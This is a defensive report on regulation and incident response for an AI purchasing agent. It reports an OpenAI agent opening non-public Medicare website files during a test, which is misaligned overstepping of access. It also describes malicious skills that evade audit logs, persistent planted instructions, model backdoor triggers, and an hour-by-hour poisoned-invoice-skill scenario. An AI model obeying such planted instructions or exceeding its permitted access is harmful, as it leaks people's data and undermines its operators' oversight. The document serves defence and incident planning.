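Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, described it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The new framework builds on a more general one from 2020 and was updated on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

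Baker McKenzie's *Singapore Governance Framework for Agentic AI Launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. The last part gives the purchasing department a role, because a buyer who approves a new phone number needs to know why the request appeared and how to check it.

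Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework covers any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including one that uses somebody else's agent. The German manufacturer uses its assistant in Germany and only rents a model server in Singapore, so the framework probably doesn't cover it. The framework would cover the manufacturer if its Singapore sales office started using the same assistant.

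In the United States, NIST is working on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper NIST published on 5 February, consists largely of questions, such as how agents differ from other software, what information an agent's identity needs to include, and how much support MCP is getting.

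The plan is to adapt existing standards such as OAuth and OpenID Connect. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would also examine logs that trace an action to the agent's identity and then to the person who delegated the permission. Such logs would help with the accountability risks described in the joint guidance, where a log shows only that a trusted agent acted.

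The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a 10 November talk on NIST's next steps. The manufacturer has nothing to comply with yet, but giving the assistant a separate identity and keeping logs that name the buyer would be useful under almost any later standard.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act treats paid and volunteer-made software

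The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847) applies to hardware and software supplied commercially on the EU market, wherever the maker is based. The US company that sells the harness to German customers therefore has the same duties as a German competitor.

The regulation's text, as adopted in 2024, sets two main dates:

- **From 11 September 2026**, makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents. This includes products they sold before that date.
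- **From 11 December 2027**, new products must meet the design requirements. Makers must assess risks, ship secure default settings, list the product's software components and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years.

A harness sold in 2025 therefore already falls under the reporting duty, but the design requirements won't apply to it unless its maker substantially modifies it after the second date.

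For open-source software, a publisher's duties depend mainly on whether they make money from it. A volunteer who publishes code for free, without commercial intent, has no duties as a maker. Donations don't change this if the volunteer isn't seeking a profit. If the Brazilian volunteer began selling an edition of the supplier-database server in the EU, that edition would be a commercial product.

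Lighter duties apply to *open-source software stewards*, organisations that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but does not face fines. A foundation that maintains the official MCP libraries could plausibly qualify, but an individual volunteer could not, because a steward must be a legal person such as a company or foundation.

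A company that builds free code into a commercial product must check the code with due care and report any flaw it finds to the maintainer. If the US vendor included the Brazilian server in its harness, the vendor would be responsible for the combined product. But the German manufacturer installed the server for its own use and does not sell it, so no commercial maker has taken on that duty.

The Act fits the invoice skill even less well. It defines software as computer code, and many skills contain only written instructions. A lawyer could argue that instructions for a model work like code, but the definition predates the skill format. Scripts in a skill are clearly code, but the Act still wouldn't cover an unpaid publisher. Hosting other people's software in an open repository doesn't by itself make a marketplace responsible for it.

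The email tool server runs only in its vendor's cloud, so it is unclear whether the Act covers it. The Act covers a remote service if a product needs the service to work and the product's maker designed the service or had it designed. It usually does not cover a separate online service. The manufacturer should ask the vendor whether it thinks the Act covers the server, and put the answer in the contract.

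### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. High-risk uses include recruitment and decisions about individuals' credit, but not checking a company's invoices. If the manufacturer used the same model and harness to rank job applicants, it would face much stricter duties.

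Since August 2025, the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have also applied. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. In that case they must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. These duties can apply to a Chinese laboratory that offers its model in the EU. They don't set a maximum attack success rate, so a developer can comply even if its model still follows instructions hidden in an invoice.

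The manufacturer may count as the *provider* of the assistant as well as its user, because it assembled the system and put it into service for its own use. A provider must make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know they are doing so, unless this is obvious. A short notice in the assistant's emails to suppliers would meet this requirement at almost no cost.

### Reporting deadlines

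Other laws apply to the manufacturer whether or not it uses AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the names and contact details in its supplier records. The EU's NIS2 directive, which Germany put into national law in December 2025, covers medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including makers of machinery and vehicles. China's 2021 rules on software flaws matter for components from Chinese companies.

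| Rule | Who must report | What they report | Deadline after learning of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Maker of a commercial product | A flaw that attackers are exploiting | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix being available |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Maker of a commercial product | A severe incident affecting the product's security | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report a month later |
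| NIS2 | Company in a listed sector | A significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the personal data | A breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |
| China's 2021 rules | Maker of a network product in China | A flaw in the product, exploited or not | 48 hours |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours, so the manufacturer should check the current figure when it writes its procedures.

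These reporting periods start separately. Suppose the US harness company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that attackers are using a flaw in its product. It has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to warn the European authorities. If it tells the manufacturer on Wednesday morning that supplier contacts leaked, the manufacturer's 72 hours run until Saturday morning. If a contract required notice within a day and the manufacturer heard on Tuesday morning instead, the 72 hours would end on Friday morning.

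### China's warnings about OpenClaw

In February 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that badly configured copies of OpenClaw could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. It advised organisations to check whether their copies were reachable from the internet and to strengthen logins and access controls. The ministry did not ban the program, and its concern was how people had set it up rather than its creator's Austrian nationality.

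Chinese authorities then went further for their own institutions. Bloomberg reported in March that government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. These notices don't apply to the German manufacturer, but they could affect it if a Chinese state-owned customer refused to exchange orders with an agent.

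The February advice closely resembles the joint guidance from the five Western-aligned countries. Both emphasise access control and exposure, so governments that distrust each other's technology can still agree on how to configure an agent.

### The dispute over country of origin

The joint guidance recommends components from "trusted sources" but doesn't name any countries. Some governments have separately restricted products from specific companies. In June 2024, the United States banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in February 2025 Australia removed DeepSeek's products from government systems.

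People who favour such restrictions point first to the maker's legal obligations. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, so a company's good intentions may not protect its customers. Under the 48-hour reporting rule, the Chinese state can also learn of a flaw before users elsewhere have fixed it. Testing can't prove a component safe, because no tester can try every possible trigger in a model, and a later update can make a harmless product harmful. A government that waits for proof of harm may get it only during a crisis, when replacing the component is hardest. If a good substitute exists, the government may lose little by giving up the suspect component.

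States have done this before. From 1970, the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world. They had many of the machines weakened so that they could read the messages. Buyers had no practical way to discover this by using the machines.

Their opponents can cite the same case, because the buyers had trusted a company in neutral Switzerland, and a rule based on official nationality would have approved the machines. Attackers have also used stolen accounts and malicious updates against components from companies that a Western list of approved countries would accept, including LiteLLM, Trivy, Amazon Q and Drift. A ban on Chinese components would have stopped none of those attacks, and it might have made customers less careful with the components that remained.

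A component's nationality is also hard to assign. Contributors to one open-source project may live in twenty countries, and a stranger can put any company's name on a skill, as the author of DeepSeek-Claw did. Other states have legal powers over their companies too. The US CLOUD Act, for example, lets American authorities require American providers to hand over data they store abroad. Critics of country bans would therefore judge each component by its code, its update process, what it can access and its maintainers' record.

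Bans can also damage shared standards. After the United States restricted trade with Huawei in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could still discuss technical details in standards groups where Huawei took part. The US Commerce Department changed its rules in June 2020 to allow these discussions. The same problem could arise at the Agentic AI Foundation, where Huawei and Ant Group are members alongside OpenAI. If the foundation split, a German company might need one set of connectors for American agents and another for Chinese ones.

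The list of known attacks is weaker evidence against origin rules than it first appears. Most of those attackers wanted credentials or money and were caught because they struck many victims. An intelligence service would probably choose few targets and try to stay hidden. But a lack of known cases is not by itself evidence that hidden ones exist.

Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the dispute:

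- A confirmed case in which a government forced a maker to alter an AI model or agent tool would strengthen the argument for restrictions, especially if reviewers had passed the altered version.
- Researchers could plant triggers in some models and ask independent teams to find them. If the teams found nearly all of them, the argument that tests can't exclude hidden flaws would lose much of its force.
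- Reviewers who don't know the makers' countries could compare similar components of similar age and budget. A large difference in serious flaws would make origin a useful warning sign.
- Researchers could track whether companies leave shared standards groups, or publish incompatible versions, after a government restricts their members.

None of the studies of foreign models described earlier, including CAISI's hijacking tests, does this.

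Until better evidence exists, the weight given to a component's country of origin should depend on the harm the component could cause and on whether its maker still has access to it. Origin should matter more for a remote service that handles defence secrets, because the operator can read the data and change the program every day. A downloaded model that compares invoices on a German server raises less concern, because the laboratory that made it can't update that copy and the database will reject a false bank account even if the model contains a trigger. A ministry and a company buying bearings can therefore reasonably reach different decisions about the same model.

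### Duties for the purchasing assistant

The table assumes the manufacturer keeps its current components and doesn't resell the assistant. "Agree" means the rules and guidance support the same approach. "Conflict" means following one makes it harder to follow another. "Nobody" means no one outside the manufacturer has a clear legal duty.

| Duty | Who has it | Where it comes from | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
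| Limit the assistant's access | Manufacturer | Joint guidance and Singapore's framework; GDPR for personal data | Agree |
| Name the people responsible for its actions | Manufacturer | Joint guidance and Singapore's framework | Agree |
| Decide which tasks are acceptable | Manufacturer | Joint guidance limits agents to low-risk tasks; Singapore's framework has organisations assess and limit the risk | Conflict, on a strict reading |
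| Keep detailed logs | Manufacturer | Joint guidance favours comprehensive logs; GDPR limits how much personal data to keep, and for how long | Conflict |
| Fix and report flaws in the harness | US software company | Cyber Resilience Act | Agree |
| Handle newly found flaws in Chinese software sold in the EU | Chinese maker | China's rules require a report within 48 hours; the EU requires one only if attackers are using the flaw | Conflict, because one government may learn of the flaw first |
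| Fix flaws in the supplier-database server | The volunteer, if willing | No legal duty while the work is unpaid and non-commercial | Nobody |
| Check the invoice skill for malicious instructions | Neither the unknown publisher nor the marketplace | Joint guidance leaves the check to whoever builds the agent | Nobody |
| Secure the email tool server | US vendor | Its contract, and the Cyber Resilience Act if the service belongs to a product | Unclear |
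| Make the model resist hostile invoices | Laboratory in China, in part | AI Act duties for general-purpose models, without a pass mark for hijacking | Nobody has to meet a set level |
| Control what the Japanese supplier's agent does with a request | Japanese supplier | The supply contract | Nobody, unless the contract covers it |

The manufacturer can resolve the conflict over logs by storing the tool name, record number and changed fields for, say, a year and deleting full email texts after a few weeks. The remaining records are enough to trace an altered phone number without keeping a second archive of everyone's correspondence. The manufacturer's data protection officer should approve the retention periods, and the joint guidance says it should not be treated as legal advice.

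A contract can fill the gaps for the email vendor and the Japanese supplier. It should require notice of a security incident within 24 hours, name a contact who is available outside office hours, and list the other companies that receive the manufacturer's data. The manufacturer has no such contract with the Brazilian volunteer or the skill's unknown publisher. It could pay the volunteer for maintenance, but replacing both components with its own would be simpler and would give them an owner who must respond to incidents.

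## Responding when a component is compromised

Suppose the manufacturer keeps the invoice skill, and a version it reviewed and approved turns out to contain a malicious instruction. The assistant will keep running with valid access tokens until somebody intervenes, so people need to know in advance what to do first:

1. Detect the problem. A credible sign is enough to move on, because finding the cause can take days.
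2. Stop the agent. Suspend the harness and anything that restarts it, but leave the machine on, since switching it off erases its working memory.
3. Revoke the agent's tokens and change its passwords, using a different computer.
4. Preserve the evidence before anyone cleans up.
5. Remove the component and every copy of it.
6. Find out what it read, changed and sent.
7. Notify the people and authorities concerned. The first warning should go out while step 6 is still under way.
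8. Restore the workflow from clean parts and test it.

Revoking a token may alert the attacker to the investigation, which is an argument for swapping steps 3 and 4. For the purchasing assistant, however, another hour of access to the mailbox would probably do more harm than alerting the attacker.

Stopping everything can also do harm. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may shut down far too much if they can't tell why an AI system acted or how far the damage extends. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends deciding beforehand what a company can isolate without halting production, and what harm doing nothing would cause. The manufacturer's decision is easy because its buyers can check 20 invoices a day by hand.

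Saul also recommends listing every account, key and token that an agent uses. A leak at the coding-agent company OpenCode shows why. The company told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had leaked. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, reports that the leak affected 1.4% of users and that some found unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 from a single night. Only the account holder could cancel a leaked key, and had to do so with the provider that issued it.

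### What to log beforehand

Nobody can reconstruct an attack from records that the workflow never kept. The manufacturer needs these:

| Record | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Version and hash of every component at each start | Was the malicious version running, and since when? |
| Tool descriptions exactly as the model received them | Did a tool server send poisoned text? |
| Every call with its time, arguments and result, including refused calls | What did the agent read, change, send or attempt? |
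| The identity and token behind each call, by reference number | Which access does someone have to revoke? |
| Each approval, with the approver's name and what the screen displayed | Did a person agree to this, and to what exactly? |
| The buyer's request that started the task | Did anyone ask for this call? |

The log should never contain the tokens themselves, or a thief could steal them from there. The manufacturer should also send the records to a separate machine where the assistant's account can't alter them.

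The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data, because the specification leaves the details of logging to developers. The agency wants logs that trace a sequence of actions across sessions and help detect warning signs such as malformed requests and failed authorisations.

### Why a hijacked agent can look normal

A hijacked agent can usually act through access it already has. Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill uses the agent's authenticated sessions, so the log shows the usual account and tools. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, adds that an account can have the right to use a tool even when the current task doesn't justify it, so someone reading the log has to compare each call with the request that prompted it.

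In February 2026, the security company Mitiga tested how much a log would reveal by publishing a skill on skills.sh disguised as a testing utility. According to Li and colleagues, the skill sent out a developer's whole codebase over four user interactions and left the audit log empty. They argue that even a complete log of the agent's actions may not expose such a theft, because agents normally read files and use the network. A monitor needs a description of what the skill should read and where it should send data, but the skill format doesn't require one.

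This is one demonstration by a company that sells security services, so it can't show how often monitoring fails. Better evidence is scarce. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring deployed AI systems, and reported repeated calls for more guidance on how to do it.

As with skill scanners, most alarms will be false when real incidents are rare. According to Lebanon24's article, a laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of those runs would have raised about 1,410 false alarms.

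The purchasing assistant should be easier to monitor than a general coding agent because it makes only about 80 calls a day, and most follow the same pattern. The manufacturer could set an alarm for any email that no buyer requested, any look-up of a supplier not named on the current invoice, and any change to the assistant's standing instructions. It could also add an invented supplier to the database and set an alarm for any access to that record. An attack that stayed within one genuine supplier's record would not trigger that last alarm, and none of these alarms would catch a false invoice total.

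### Why removal from a marketplace is not enough

When a marketplace removes a malicious skill, new users can no longer install it there, but existing users still have the files. After the skills.sh campaign, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* noted that people who had installed the skills still had to delete them by hand. Li and colleagues explain that the skill format has no way to send a cancellation to installed copies.

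*Technical Report* (2026) examined 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. At least eight malicious skills were still public on the ClawHub marketplace when the report was published.

The manufacturer's precautions create further copies of the compromised component. Its private registry would keep the malicious version that the manufacturer had approved, and the version pin would keep the assistant using it. The test machine and the backups may contain it too.

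Deleting all of these may not be enough. Many agents load a file of standing instructions at startup, and some also keep notes for later sessions. A malicious skill can add an instruction to either. Li and colleagues note that the agent can't distinguish this instruction from one the user wrote, so it may keep following it after the skill is gone. A skill can also change the harness's settings, for instance to approve dangerous actions in advance. The manufacturer should therefore compare these files with clean copies. Making them read-only during normal work can prevent much of the problem, and Li and colleagues say existing harnesses could support this.

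Zenity Labs advises victims of the skills.sh campaign to treat both the agent and its machine as compromised if the malware ran, and to replace every credential within reach if they can't rule out that it ran. The malware may have run even if none is found on the disk, because one of the attacker's loaders deleted the downloaded program after 60 seconds. Records of outgoing connections are better evidence, as long as the search covers every address the attacker used, including the new one that a download was moved to on 30 July.

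### Coordinating a removal across borders

No single body can order a skill's removal everywhere. The publisher of an invoice skill might live in Brazil and the marketplace operator might be American, while the model runs in Singapore and the victim is a German manufacturer. A German court can give orders to the manufacturer, but it can't directly compel people in the other countries to delete a file or hand over logs. Police can ask their foreign counterparts for help, but this often takes months.

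Removal depends largely on operators acting voluntarily. Vercel and Microsoft removed the Paperclip skills within hours, but both are large companies with staff to handle such reports. The operator of a small site that copies listings from GitHub may never read a report sent to it.

Coordination is more orderly for ordinary software flaws. Whoever finds a flaw reports it to the maker, often with help from a national response team such as the one at Germany's cyber security office, the BSI. The flaw receives a CVE number, the maker releases a fix, and response teams in other countries issue warnings under the same number. Companies can then search their inventories for affected versions. The OSV database similarly assigns identifiers to malicious packages. Both of the Paperclip attacker's Python packages have one, which security tools can match to a package's name and version.

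This system works less well for components made of instructions. A CVE entry normally describes a flaw that a maker can fix, but a malicious skill works as its author intended. The same text can appear on five marketplaces under five names, often without a version number, and changing one word gives it a different hash. An instruction in an agent's notes has no package name. A response team may also fail to reproduce the harm, because its model might ignore an instruction that the victim's model followed.

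Li and colleagues analysed seven incidents involving skills. Only one, a pair of flaws in how Claude Code handled its settings, came from a defect in a product's code. Both flaws received CVE numbers, and Anthropic fixed them. Zenity Labs instead identified the Paperclip skills by their repository addresses, file hashes and the web addresses they contacted. A company can search its machines for those details, but someone has to find the report first.

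The Eurasia Review article proposes a common format for incident reports, covering the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how the incident was contained, and its effects. For a malicious skill, the report should also include the exact instruction and the model and harness that followed it. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes ongoing sharing of safety information from formal notices to an authority. The manufacturer would need to do both, because a notice to a German regulator might not reach other users of the skill.

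### Notification in the Australian Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test, and no outside attacker is known to have directed it. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The case is useful mainly because it shows how slowly news of an incident can travel.

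Documents released by the government in November make it possible to divide up the delay. The dates in this table come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which gives the access date as 19 June because it uses Australian time:

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before OpenAI documented the incident | 18 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 55 days |
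| Before OpenAI told the Australian government | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Before anyone at the agency opened the email | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| Before the agency told the national cyber security centre | 11 to 15 September | Four days |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* combines the first two stages in its 84-day figure. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI emailed the agency.

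OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed past activity. The government's systems had missed it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation will examine why. If the agency kept its logs for only a month, it would have had little left to examine by the time it learned of the incident.

The second delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). A company needs to check that a report is true, but it can send a short warning with the time of the incident, the affected website and what it doesn't yet know, and add details later. The EU's staged reporting deadlines work this way. OpenAI might reasonably delay publication while a flaw is still open, but it should promptly send a private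 warning to the organisation that has to fix it.

OpenAI also sent its email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency checked the inbox once a day, and the minister responsible said that it attracted hoaxes. A telephone call to the national cyber security centre might have saved several days. The manufacturer could have to send or receive a similar notice. It should publish a security address that someone reads throughout the working day, and if its assistant harms a supplier, it should call the supplier and make sure that the right person has the message.

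### NIST's guidance on agent incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US cyber security agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current official term for AI, so the document also covers existing systems. It contains ten voluntary practices, grouped into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

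Several of the practices described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* would suit the purchasing assistant. Under these practices, organisations should define the limits of each agent's actions, place bait that reveals when an agent has gone beyond them, and decide in advance when to shut it down. The triggers for a shutdown include a monitor that fails or that someone has tampered with. Before a restart, organisations should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work.

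However, the document concerns "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, because an adversary directed them. The Medicare case appears to fit the definition, but an attack through a poisoned invoice skill doesn't.

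Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticised the document in December for neglecting the organisations that agents harm. He objects that it excludes prompt injection and omits the identity and token logs a victim would need. Parnes has a commercial interest in the subject, as he is chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells incident response services. The BeyondTrust article raises a similar problem with the definition. Investigators seldom know at the start of an incident whether an attacker directed the agent, so they can't yet tell whether the guidance covers it.

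The criticism fairly describes what is missing, but it is less fair as a complaint about this document, which is mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents. The document also refers to a separate US report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But a company whose files an agent has opened still has to work out for itself which logs to request, and from whom.

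NIST plans to fill part of the gap by updating its general incident guide and its advice on logs with material on agents and the AI supply chain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes a sample playbook for detecting prompt injection, which is closer to the manufacturer's problem.

### A poisoned invoice skill, hour by hour

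In this example, the manufacturer has already reduced the assistant's permissions and requires a buyer to approve each new phone number. It then installs a new version of the invoice skill, which contains an added instruction to answer any invoice marked "RC" with a list of recent supplier contacts and to adopt the phone number on that invoice. The reviewer mistook the instruction for an accounting rule, and none of the test invoices carried the mark. The attacker also controls the mailbox of a small gasket supplier on the manufacturer's approved list.

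The manufacturer discovers the problem on Thursday of the following week:

| Time | What the manufacturer does | What it learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:10 | A buyer calls the gasket supplier on a number the accounts department already had, to confirm a new phone number | The supplier never sent the invoice |
| 09:20 | An administrator suspends the harness and its scheduled tasks, and cancels emails still waiting to go out | One waiting email contains a contact list that nobody requested |
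| 09:30 | From another computer, the administrator revokes the mail tokens, including refresh tokens, and changes the database password | Any access token that the mail service can't cancel early will expire by 10:30 |
| 10:00 | The administrator copies the machine's memory, disk and logs, and asks the email vendor and the model's host to keep theirs | It is 5 p.m. in Singapore and 4 a.m. in New York, so the vendor's out-of-hours contact matters |
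| 11:30 | A programmer compares the skill with the previous version, then searches for copies | The added sentence is also in the private registry, on the test machine and in the assistant's notes |
| 12:30 | The administrator removes these copies from use and blocks the skill's hash | The evidence copy remains, offline |
| 13:00 | The programmer compares every email and database change since installation with the buyers' requests | The assistant sent 14 unrequested replies, with details of 35 people at other suppliers, but changed no phone numbers |
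| 14:00 | The data protection officer sends a first notice, and buyers call the affected suppliers | The 72-hour GDPR period would end on Sunday, so waiting until Monday would be too late |
| 16:00 | The manufacturer sends the skill's hash, address and added sentence to the marketplace, the repository's host and the BSI | Another marketplace also lists the skill, so its operator needs the same report |

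On Friday, the administrator rebuilds the server from a clean image and issues new tokens. The manufacturer no longer trusts the publisher, so an employee writes a replacement skill while the buyers keep checking invoices by hand. The assistant goes back into service the next Wednesday, after the one-hour test, which now includes an "RC" invoice, and a check that the alarms and the shutdown control work.

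The daily hash check raised no alarm during those nine working days, because the assistant was running exactly the version that the manufacturer had approved. An alarm for emails that no buyer had requested would have caught the first of the 14 replies. If the detailed log had recorded only that the assistant sent 14 emails, and not their contents, the manufacturer might have had to warn its contacts at all 1,200 suppliers.
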